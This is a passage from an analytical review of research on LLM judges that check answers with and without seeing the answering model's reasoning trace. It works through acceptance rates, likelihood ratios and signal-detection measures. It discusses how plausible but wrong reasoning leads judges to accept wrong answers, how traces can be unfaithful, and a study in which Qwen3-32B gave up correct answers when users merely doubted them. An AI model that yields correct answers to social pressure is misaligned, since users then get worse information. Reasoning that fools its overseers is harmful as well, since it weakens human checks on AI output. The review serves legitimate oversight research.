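Stronger models' errors were also harder to detect in other experiments. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's step-by-step solutions without a reference. The judges could reason before giving a verdict. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much more capable Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for multiple-choice knowledge questions. The difference was much smaller for correct solutions, because most judges accepted most of them whichever model had written them.

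Zhou and colleagues always showed the judges the whole solution, so their results can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answer. A strong model's wrong answers could be harder to reject even without the reasoning. But when Tu and colleagues withheld the traces, GPT-4o accepted only 17% of wrong answers from the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 30% from Qwen3-8B. The stronger model's wrong answers were harder to reject only when the judges could see the reasoning.

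### Maths questions

A trace should be more useful for a maths problem than for a question about a date, because it contains working that a judge can check without already knowing the answer. On GSM8K, agreement rose for all ten judges when they saw Qwen3-8B's traces. But Qwen3-8B had answered 94.0% of the questions correctly, so a judge could have scored 94.0% by accepting every answer. No judge exceeded that score by more than a point.

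Seeing the trace raised Qwen3-8B's agreement on these answers from 75.2% to 94.6% but made it worse at catching errors. It accepted nearly all the correct answers, where before it had rejected almost a quarter of them. It also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 12, and its likelihood ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.2.

To avoid this problem, Tu and colleagues made a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to MATH500 problems. A judge that accepted every answer, or rejected every answer, would score 50%. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

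| Judge | Agreement without and with the trace | Correct answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% to 57.9% | 62 to 70 | 37 to 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% to 56.4% | 66 to 70 | 24 to 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% to 63.6% | 56 to 68 | 52 to 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% to 56.4% | 70 to 70 | 58 to 61 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% to 90.0% | 65 to 62 | 1 to 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% to 62.1% | 68 to 55 | 49 to 38 |

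Five of the six judges agreed with the labels less often when they saw the answering model's reasoning. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest judges, which accepted 12 more correct answers and 3 fewer wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio rose from 1.1 to 1.4.

That exception is uncertain because the published figures seem to conflict. The full MATH500 sample contains 76 wrong answers, and according to the published percentages, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 25 of them with the trace. If the 70 wrong answers in the balanced set came from those 76, it can't have accepted 49 of those 70 in the same run. Either the judge ran again and gave very different verdicts, or one of the figures is wrong. But the ratio also rose in the full sample, from 1.6 to 2.8, so the trace may still have helped this judge.

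The results for the full sample also appear to contain a misprint. The paper reports that Claude's agreement rose from 77.8% without the trace to 89.4% with it, but the error rates it gives for the same verdicts imply that agreement fell from 89.4% to 77.8%.

GPT-4o judged 134 of the 140 answers correctly without seeing any reasoning or writing any of its own. A one-word verdict leaves little room for calculation, so it may have memorized many of the solutions, which have been public since 2021. If so, the trace could only interfere with its recall.

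Reasoning can contain useful information even when a judge uses it poorly. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that measures how improbable an answer is under a second model, without asking for a verdict, and treats improbable answers as more likely to be wrong. On GSM8K, the method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 66% of the time when it covered the whole reasoning and about 62% when it covered only the final number, compared with 50% by chance. The reasoning added some information, but most of what the method could use was already in the final answer.

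### Do strong judges really benefit?

The evidence that strong judges benefit from the trace comes mainly from Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions. But 76.8% of those answers were wrong, so a judge could have reached 76.8% agreement by marking every answer wrong without reading it. Only two of the twenty agreement figures in the first table are higher, GLM-4-Z1-32B's without the trace and Claude's with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained almost 13 points from the trace and was still just below 76.8%.

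Claude did beat it, but by becoming much stricter. Without the trace, it accepted 91% of the correct answers and 29% of the wrong ones. With the trace, it accepted 56% and 8%. Its agreement still rose because there were more than three times as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the extra wrong answers it rejected outnumbered the extra correct ones. If half of the answers had been correct and its acceptance rates had stayed the same, its agreement would have fallen from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1's would still have risen, from 73% to 76%.

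Claude's likelihood ratio more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.4, so its acceptances became better evidence. Among the answers it accepted, the correct share rose from 49% to 69%. Its rejections became worse evidence, since 13% of the answers it rejected with the trace were correct, up from 4% without it. This change might suit someone who wants to publish only answers that are very likely to be true, but it would be worse for someone who has to replace every rejected answer by hand.

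The likelihood ratio of an acceptance can also rise just because a judge has become more demanding, and it would then have learned nothing from the traces. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how plausible each answer is and accepts those above some threshold. The impressions of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with the same spread but different averages. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is

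d′ = z(P(accepts | correct)) − z(P(accepts | wrong))

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. If the judge only moves its threshold, both acceptance rates change but d′ stays the same. If it gets better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, d′ rises.

On Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, d′ did not rise for any of the strong judges when they saw the traces. It went from 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude, from 1.7 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. With only 116 correct answers, falls of this size could be chance. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, a stricter Claude could have accepted 56% of the correct answers and only about 4% of the wrong ones without the traces, which is better than it did with them. One pair of acceptance rates isn't enough to test whether the bell curves describe the judge well, so the traces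 may still have helped Claude, but its gain in agreement doesn't prove that they did.

The losses with DeepSeek-V3.1's traces, by contrast, are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o's d′ fell from 2.5 to 0.7 and Claude's from 2.6 to 0.4, so both judges lost most of their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Claude's results with the other Qwen3 models are another reason for caution. Without traces, it accepted 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 14.0% of Qwen3-14B's and 11.8% of Qwen3-32B's, although the larger models were right more often. It accepted 91% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, 36% of Qwen3-14B's and 29% of Qwen3-32B's. Something other than the traces must have made it much more lenient with Qwen3-8B's answers. With traces, its agreement improved only on Qwen3-8B's answers, where it had the most room to become stricter.

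Claude's likelihood ratio gives slightly more support for showing the judge the reasoning. For Qwen3-14B's answers, it rose from 8.8 to about 21 while agreement stayed the same, but that increase depends on Claude accepting 5 wrong answers instead of 14. For Qwen3-32B's answers, it fell from 11.5 to 9.6. GPT-4o's ratio fell slightly for both models' answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1's hardly changed.

### How the design affects the results

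Because the judge is told to reply "certain" only when sure, it should say "uncertain" about an answer it thinks is probably right, and the study counts that reply as a rejection. This may explain why Claude accepted so few of the larger models' correct answers. It also means that a trace can change a verdict without changing which answer the judge thinks is best. After reading that some sources mention 1957, a judge might still think that 1958 is the most likely date for Toyota's arrival but no longer be sure.

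The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which probably matters less for facts than for maths. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that judges usually reach the same verdicts on factual recall whether or not they reason, but that reasoning helps them check intermediate steps in maths and code. A judge that worked through a GSM8K trace line by line might have caught some of the errors that Qwen3-8B missed.

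Another model produced the labels, and its errors could also affect the results. Both conditions used the same labels, so these errors can't easily explain a large change between the two. They could still distort a high likelihood ratio, which depends on a small number of accepted wrong answers. When Claude saw the traces, it accepted 29 answers from Qwen3-8B that were labeled wrong. If ten of those were correct, Claude's likelihood ratio would be about 12 instead of 7.4.

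### Judges released in 2026

All judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier. A search found no repetition of the experiment that used text-only factual questions and judges released in 2026. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tests whether newer models can find defects in a trace, not whether the trace helps them judge the answer. GPT-5.4 did best, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed many real defects.

The closest later experiment, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses questions about images, including medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 84 of them correct and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges saw the image, question and answer, without a reference answer. They assessed each answer both alone and with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. In one condition the explanation was step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced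 along with the answer, the nearest equivalent to a trace.

With this reasoning in the prompt, the judges accepted on average 71% of the wrong answers, up from 58%, and 88% of the correct answers, up from 77%. Cai and colleagues used the signal detection method and found a clear shift in the threshold towards acceptance, but no clear change in average d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges' gains on correct answers offset most of their losses on wrong ones.

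Judges often reversed verdicts they had seemed confident about. They could rate an answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called definitely incorrect once it saw a plausible explanation.

Much like the weak judges in the earlier study, the open models were more susceptible than the commercial ones. Their rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. With the step-by-step reasoning, the newest commercial judges varied: GPT-5.4 accepted eight more of the 96 wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted two fewer, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted six fewer. Differences this small could easily be noise, and Luna became more inclined to accept wrong answers in a separate test with other images.

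Cai and colleagues set the judges' own reasoning to the lowest level available, so the results may understate what these models can do. The explanations also differ from raw traces because the generator had to argue briefly for a single answer, which leaves little room for second thoughts such as the remark about 1957 in the Toyota trace. The judges therefore saw fewer of the signs of doubt that might have made Claude stricter when it read Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

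## What can the reasoning reveal that the answer alone does not?

Besides second thoughts, a trace can contain guesses, false statements and contradictions that a one-word answer leaves out. A judge may recognize these even when it cannot tell whether the answer is right.

### The "21 Guns" trace

Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to identify the girl in Green Day's song "21 Guns". The model answered Amanda Kessel, but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly. In its trace, the model placed the song on the album *American Idiot*, suggested that the girl might be a fan who took part in the video shoot, and wrote that it believed her name was Amanda Kessel. It then wrote that it would check, but in the published extract it only repeated that Kessel was a fan who took part in the video.

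A judge that sees only the name can't tell whether the model remembered it or made it up. The trace suggests a guess, since its wording goes from "maybe" to "I believe" to "yes" without any new information.

The trace also puts "21 Guns" on the wrong album. The song is on *21st Century Breakdown*, and a judge that never learned who appears in the video may well know the band's albums. Tu and colleagues use the example to show how reasoning misleads weak judges, because the story that follows the mistake is consistent and plausible. But a judge that recognizes the mistake has a reason to doubt the rest of the trace.

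How strongly a mistake in the reasoning counts against the answer depends on how often such mistakes accompany correct answers. The album doesn't determine who appeared in the video, so a model could get the album wrong and the name right. Suppose the judge can recognize mistakes in 20% of the traces behind wrong answers and 5% of those behind correct ones. Finding one then divides the odds that the answer is correct by four. For Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, of which 23.2% were correct, the chance that an answer is correct would fall to 7%.

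In the simple model of a judge used earlier, a judge that knew 40% of the answers and accepted half of the rest had a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If it also rejects every answer it can't check whose trace contains a recognizable mistake, the ratio rises to 2.9. But if reading traces also makes it accept 90% of the remaining unchecked answers instead of half, the ratio falls to 2.1, which is lower than without traces.

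### Contradictions and discarded answers

A judge needs even less knowledge to spot a contradiction. If a trace gives a president's term as 1953 to 1961 but later gives 1963 as the year he signed the law in question, a judge that knows nothing about the law can still see that something is wrong.

Sometimes the trace contains a better answer than the one the model gave, as the Toyota trace did. A judge that would not have produced 1957 itself might still pick it as the right year when given both years.

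A discarded answer can also be wrong. In ten responses on *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a test of general knowledge and verbal reasoning, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found a good answer, explored wrong alternatives and then returned to the good one. Alternative answers may also be less common than the amount of rechecking suggests. According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), about 87% of the traces from three mid-sized models contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace.

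A false statement in the reasoning helps a judge only if the judge recognizes that it is false. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to say how oxygen behaves in acidic and basic solutions. The model correctly worked out that oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solutions. It then stated that acid speeds up oxygen's reactions by supplying the protons they need, and concluded that oxygen reacts faster in acid, when the expected answer was slower. The conclusion follows from the false statement about acid, so a judge that doesn't know the chemistry would find nothing wrong with the reasoning.

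### When the trace and the answer disagree

A model can also reason to one answer and then give another. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found many such cases when users challenged a model's correct answers. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a multiple-choice question about where tonsil tissue is commonly found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model's trace again concluded that the tissue is found between two folds of the throat, but its reply chose a different option, which listed three sites.

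Li and colleagues asked each question once and then challenged the model eight times, in random order. Some challenges expressed doubt or claimed that most people disagreed, and two suggested a particular wrong answer. None offered new evidence. For questions the model had first answered correctly, they found its first wrong reply and checked whether the trace for that reply still reached the correct answer.

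They ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off, using 700 general-knowledge questions from MT-Consistency and 700 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering 14 subjects. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Questions and mode | Correct answers given up | Reasoning still correct | Reasoning wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, thinking on | 67 | 34 (50.7%) | 33 |
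| MT-Consistency, thinking off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking on | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) | 70 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers. The counts seem to fit a milder interpretation. With thinking on, the model gave up far fewer correct answers, mainly because its reasoning went wrong much less often. Cases where it gave up a correct answer despite correct reasoning rose only from 23 to 34 and from 12 to 20. Their share rose to half largely because cases with faulty reasoning had become rare.

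The researchers used another copy of Qwen3-32B to identify the answer each trace reached. This trace reader received up to 6,000 characters of the trace and the list of valid option letters, but not the question or the correct answer. It had to return the letter that the reasoning reached, or N if there was no clear conclusion. Hiding the question made it harder for the reader to substitute its own answer.

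Li and colleagues then gave 260 of the traces to GPT-4o with the same instructions. The first reader had found a correct conclusion followed by a wrong answer in 100 of these. GPT-4o chose the same letter in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different letter in one. When the trace and the answer had both been correct, it agreed with the first reader in 99 of 100 cases. This suggests most of the mismatches are real, although some of the traces were ambiguous. But both readers saw the same shortened text, so if the cut removed the end of a long trace, neither could have noticed a change of conclusion there.

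A further test makes it less likely that the mismatches are only reading errors. The researchers measured which letter was most probable immediately after the trace, before the model wrote its reply. In 84% of 80 mismatches, the most probable letter was the correct one, but the model then gave a wrong one.

A judge without a reference can notice that the trace and the answer disagree, but it can't assume that the trace is right. The same test included 197 cases in which the trace reached a wrong answer and the reply was correct. When the model rewrote its replies on MT-Consistency to match the trace, 56% of the rewrites made the reply worse and 13% corrected a mistake. Li and colleagues explain that after several challenges the trace also mentions the user's wrong suggestion, which the model may pick up when it rewrites. A judge can avoid this problem because it only has to decide whether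 to trust the answer.

Mismatches between the trace and the final answer may be much rarer when nobody challenges the model. They were also less common on GSM8K, where the final number is normally the last step of the working. Even there, the trace was correct in 8 of the 25 cases (32%) in which Qwen3-32B gave up a correct answer.

### Do hedging, length and backtracking predict mistakes?

A judge that can't find an error in a trace might still go by how the trace is written, such as whether it hedges. In answers, though, hedging is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. A judge that rejected every hedged answer and accepted all the others would accept three quarters of the wrong answers, so its acceptance of an answer would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 for correctness.

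Written reasoning gives a model more room to hedge, and several studies have found more hedging when the model is wrong. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that both hedges and words such as "alternatively" and "however" were more common in those cases, after adjusting for length. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined the reasons models gave when categorizing classroom talk. Words such as "might" and "think" were more common in incorrect reasoning, while "because" and "therefore" were more common in correct reasoning. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found denser hedging on wrong attempts at only one kind of puzzle, with no clear difference on a second task.

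Trace length is often a stronger signal, and it is available even for some models that hide their reasoning. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long for wrong answers as for correct ones across four benchmarks, including TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. But many traces for correct answers were longer than many for wrong ones, so length was not enough to judge a single answer.

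In maths, output length can separate correct answers from wrong ones very well, as long as the questions come from one source. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used length to rank answers to MATH-500 problems. Across eight models, the method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 84% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was less accurate for every model on a benchmark it had not been fitted on, and length carried over worse than any other signal measured.

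The length of a reasoning trace may partly reflect how hard the question is. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for longer about sentences that people tended to misunderstand. A judge may already have identified a question as hard, but it still has to decide whether this answer is correct.

The evidence on backtracking, in which a model abandons or rechecks a line of reasoning, is mixed. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted words that signal backtracking in maths solutions and found fewer in correct solutions. This held in almost all cases even among solutions of similar length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found no clear relationship between self-correction and correctness after adjusting for length. The effect may also depend on the task. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*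 (2026), backtracking made models worse at factual questions and better at arithmetic with unusual rules, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation but may recall nothing new when it rechecks a date from memory.

Reasoning can also hide signs of error. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested automatic methods for detecting hallucinations. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations but made the remaining ones harder to detect, probably because writing out the reasoning makes the conclusion seem more certain. A model that would have given the answer 1958 a 40% probability might give it 95% after writing a paragraph arguing for it, and a detector that looks only at the final answer would find no sign of doubt.

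The reasoning may show some doubt that the final answer leaves out. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty at successive points in its reasoning and found that the pattern strongly predicted whether its answers to maths and logic problems were correct. However, the measurements came from the model's outputs and internal state, while an LLM judge reads only the words, which may sound confident where the model was uncertain.

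### Does well-structured reasoning go with correct answers?

Kim and Yang tried to measure the quality of reasoning from its structure. Their TRACE score uses a small classifier to label each sentence by its role, such as claim, evidence, qualification or self-check. The score rewards sentences that do a recognizable job in an argument and good sequences, such as a claim that follows from a reason. It penalizes repeated hesitation. The formula is

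TRACE = 0.7 × (validity of the sentences) + 0.3 × (coherence of the transitions)

Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.741 between average TRACE score and accuracy across 273 combinations of model and benchmark (seven models, each tested on 39 benchmarks). When they calculated the correlation separately for each model, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.91. Both results compare averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the score can identify individual correct answers.

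Average scores can correlate perfectly with average accuracy across benchmarks even if the score can't identify which answers within a benchmark are wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on an easy benchmark, where every trace scores 0.7, and 50 of 100 right on a hard one, where every trace scores 0.5. The easy benchmark has the higher score and the higher accuracy, but within each benchmark, right and wrong answers have the same score.

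The results for single answers are much weaker. Kim and Yang grouped the benchmarks into six subject areas and compared the scores of correct and wrong answers in each. Correct answers scored higher on average, by 0.071 in the natural sciences but only 0.038 in business, economics and law. They note that the gap was smaller in subjects that depend more on recalling knowledge, the main concern when a judge checks facts.

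Even these gaps may partly reflect the difficulty of the benchmarks. Pooling the two sets of questions in the invented example would give the correct answers an average score 0.095 higher than the wrong ones. Models also differ so much in style that a judge comparing the scores of two models' answers would often be comparing how the models write. All seven models answered 95% to 99% of GSM8K questions correctly, but their average TRACE scores ranged from 0.591 to 0.751.

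Kim and Yang also chose the rules for good and bad transitions by testing many versions and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, which probably made the correlation look stronger. They acknowledge that the score measures structure, not truth. The mistaken argument about oxygen scored 0.86, while a hesitant trace by a different model that reached the correct psychiatric diagnosis scored 0.42.

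### Does the trace have to be faithful?

Many traces do not faithfully reflect what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models frequently followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also describes models that keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

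An unfaithful trace can still be evidence about the answer. The strength of the evidence is again a likelihood ratio, here how much more often a feature of the trace appears with wrong answers than with correct ones. In the "21 Guns" calculation this ratio was 4, and the calculation didn't assume that the mistake about the album caused the mistake about the girl. Both could have resulted from the model knowing little about the song. Similarly, when a student copies an answer and then invents the working, the working doesn't show where the answer came from, but mistakes in it may still show that the student doesn't understand the subject.

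A faithful trace can also be useless as evidence. If a model has learned a false date, its trace may accurately describe the date as recalled, in the same words as for a true one. Traces help the judge only if their content differs between correct and wrong answers, which faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee.

Faithfulness still matters indirectly. A model that settles on an answer and then writes whatever supports it may produce equally good arguments for true and false answers, which would bring the ratio close to 1. A pattern that isn't closely tied to how the model reaches its answers may also disappear when developers change the training. In a similar case, Kim and Yang rewarded a small model for its TRACE score and the length of its reasoning but not for correct answers, and it learned to write well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant.

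### Can judges tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a trace shows which steps influenced the answer. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step and had the model continue from that point 50 times. The share of continuations that reached the original answer gave an estimate of how likely that answer was at each point. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

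importance = P(original answer | reasoning including the step) − P(original answer | reasoning before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. This did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point. The two remarks look similar, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

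Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Without a hint in the prompt, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt hinted at an answer, only 15% did, although the model still wrote out its reasoning.

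The researchers then asked four Qwen models to find the consequential steps in maths solutions from the text alone. The larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models specifically for the task helped, mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that these trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, about the maximum the noise allowed. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were consequential, when about 70% was possible.

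The better result on wrong solutions may be less useful than it looks because, as Du and colleagues point out, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find. The solutions also came from small models working on maths. Stronger judges might do better, and traces about factual questions might be easier or harder to read.

A judge can spot a factual error in the reasoning, such as a song placed on the wrong album, without knowing whether it affected the answer. But if the judge can't tell which steps mattered, it may reject a correct answer because of a harmless error.

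## Why does reasoning persuade judges of wrong answers?

Many judges reject a wrong answer when they see it alone but accept it after reading the reasoning behind it. The trace may contain one early mistake, with the later steps following consistently from it. The judge may know too little to dispute the trace's claims, or it may take smooth writing as a sign of truth. It may also overlook that the trace presents the case for only one answer. More than one of these explanations could be right, and the experiments support some better than others.

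### One early mistake, then consistent steps

Tu and colleagues think reasoning misleads weak judges because it can stay coherent after an early error, as the "21 Guns" trace does after it names the wrong album.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes between unsupported premises, invalid inferences, and later steps that reuse an earlier error. If a trace's only fault is a false premise, as in the oxygen example earlier, a judge can't find it by checking whether each step follows from the last.

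Models tend to build on their own mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a "snowballing effect", in which a false premise strengthens the model's association with a false answer. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that in later stages of reasoning, models tend to attend to earlier mistaken steps, which makes the mistakes hard to correct. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions that wrongly presupposed an object in an image. With explicit reasoning, the average accuracy of five models on these questions fell from 60.9% to 40.2%, apparently because the reasoning carried the false premise forward.

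The wording can also become more confident as the reasoning proceeds. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a user who followed a factual error through a model's reasoning and noticed that the steps relying on it went from tentative to definitive. The wording of the "21 Guns" trace changes in much the same way.

These studies explain why wrong answers often come with consistent traces, but they don't show how judges react to those traces. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and replaced one step in each with a plausible step that did not follow from the earlier ones. In one test, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In another, it read the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. The judges also read the original solutions, to measure how often they reported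 errors that weren't there.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Altered solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

When o4-mini checked a single step, it was about nine times as likely to flag an altered step as a correct one. When it read whole solutions, it was only 2.3 times as likely to flag an altered solution as a correct one. GPT-4.1's ratio fell from 7.3 to 1.6. The judges could usually tell whether a given step followed, but their objections to a whole solution were much weaker evidence that it had been altered.

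Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, missed altered steps more often when the steps came earlier. One likely reason is that an early step has less text before it to contradict. A false premise in the first sentence has no earlier text to contradict, so a judge can catch it only with knowledge of the relevant fact. The judge o4-mini also missed altered steps more often when they contained few mathematical symbols. Traces about factual questions are almost entirely ordinary prose, so breaks in the logic may be even harder for judges to detect.

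The early-error explanation doesn't fully fit the "21 Guns" example, because the wrong name doesn't follow from the wrong album. Tu and colleagues also didn't test the explanation directly, which they could have done by planting a relevant mistake at different points in a trace and measuring how often judges accepted the answer.

### Does the judge simply know too little?

A judge can't dispute a false premise that it also believes, and models often share the same errors. But if ignorance were the whole explanation, traces would change verdicts only on questions the judge couldn't answer. Under the simple model of a judge used earlier, a judge that knows the answers to a share k of the questions would reject every wrong answer to those questions. It would therefore accept at most 1 − k of all the wrong answers, however persuasive the traces were.

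When Qwen3-8B judged answers to Natural Questions without the traces, its verdicts fit a k of about 35%, so it should have accepted at most 65% of the wrong answers when it saw the traces. It accepted 86%. GPT-4o's verdicts on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers fit a k of 77%, which gives a limit of 23%, but GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong answers when it saw the traces. In both cases, the traces must have overridden information that had helped the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones.

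That information may have been weak. A judge might have a faint memory of 1957, enough to cast doubt on 1958 but not to outweigh a confident paragraph supporting it. Partial ignorance would then still help explain why the judge was persuaded. Yet judges in the image experiment also gave up many verdicts that had seemed firm.

Models can also fail to use what they know. According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), nearly 70% of the hallucinations in models' reasoning concerned facts that the model knew but got wrong in that context. The finding is about models that write reasoning, but a judge reading a trace has the same misleading context in its prompt. The judge might name the right album for "21 Guns" if asked directly and still fail to notice the wrong album in the trace.

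### Irrelevant sentences in the trace

Tu and colleagues tested how judges react to the form of a trace by inserting four sentences of true but irrelevant common knowledge into Qwen3-8B's traces for Natural Questions. The sentences gave the length of a year, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult skeleton, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

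| Judge | No trace | Intact trace | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The number of bones in a skeleton is irrelevant to when Toyota came to the United States, so the drop in the pass rate measures how the judge reacts to the form of the trace. When the irrelevant sentences came at the start, every judge accepted fewer answers, although the drop for Llama 3.1 8B was very small.

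With the sentences added, the pass rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B returned to about what they had been without a trace. Those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell far below that level, so these two judges must have counted the interruption against the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of all answers, so it rejected at least 97% of the correct ones. GPT-4o rejected at least 58% of them. Tu and colleagues give only pass rates for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the sentences made any of the other judges better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

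Tu and colleagues conclude that the natural fluency of reasoning is a key factor in misleading judges. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the sentences they inserted are also fluent and disrupt the trace's relevance and coherence instead. A judge may also penalize an incoherent trace without giving extra credit to a coherent one. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest pass rate with intact traces, but its verdicts hardly changed when the traces were disrupted, so coherence can't be the main reason it accepted so many answers. It may accept almost any answer that comes with reasoning.

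A more direct test would keep the reasoning the same and change only the style. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came close to this in a study of 800 people. Each person read a model's moral judgment of a scene, with reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. For example, a reader who would report an error 60% of the time with neutral wording would do so 48% of the time with confident wording. Tone had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or trusted the model.

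### Is incoherence a fair warning sign?

It may be reasonable for a judge to distrust an interrupted trace. Outside an experiment, a model that starts listing facts about bones when asked about Toyota is probably malfunctioning, and its answer deserves less trust. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* gives some support for this. It scored the steps in models' reasoning and found that traces with hallucinations typically had large swings in the score, especially early on.

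Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% probability of being correct, and such interruptions are three times as common in traces behind wrong answers as in traces behind correct ones. Seeing an interruption should then lower the odds that the answer is correct from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The answer is still probably correct, but a judge that replies "certain" only at 80% or above will now reject it. A sensible rule about incoherent traces could therefore cause many rejections when judges may accept only answers they rate as certain.

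Following that rule was a mistake in the experiment because every trace had the same four sentences, which carried no information about the answer. But a judge that reads one trace at a time can't detect this. The results show that judges respond to the form of a trace, and doing so might help them judge answers accurately when the traces are natural.

Tu and colleagues also made some of the sentences false, for example by saying that a year has 100 days. With one false sentence at the start, pass rates fell from 61.0% to 58.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 18.4% to 13.4% for GPT-4o. Both drops are small compared with the 30 points each judge had already lost when the sentences were true but irrelevant.

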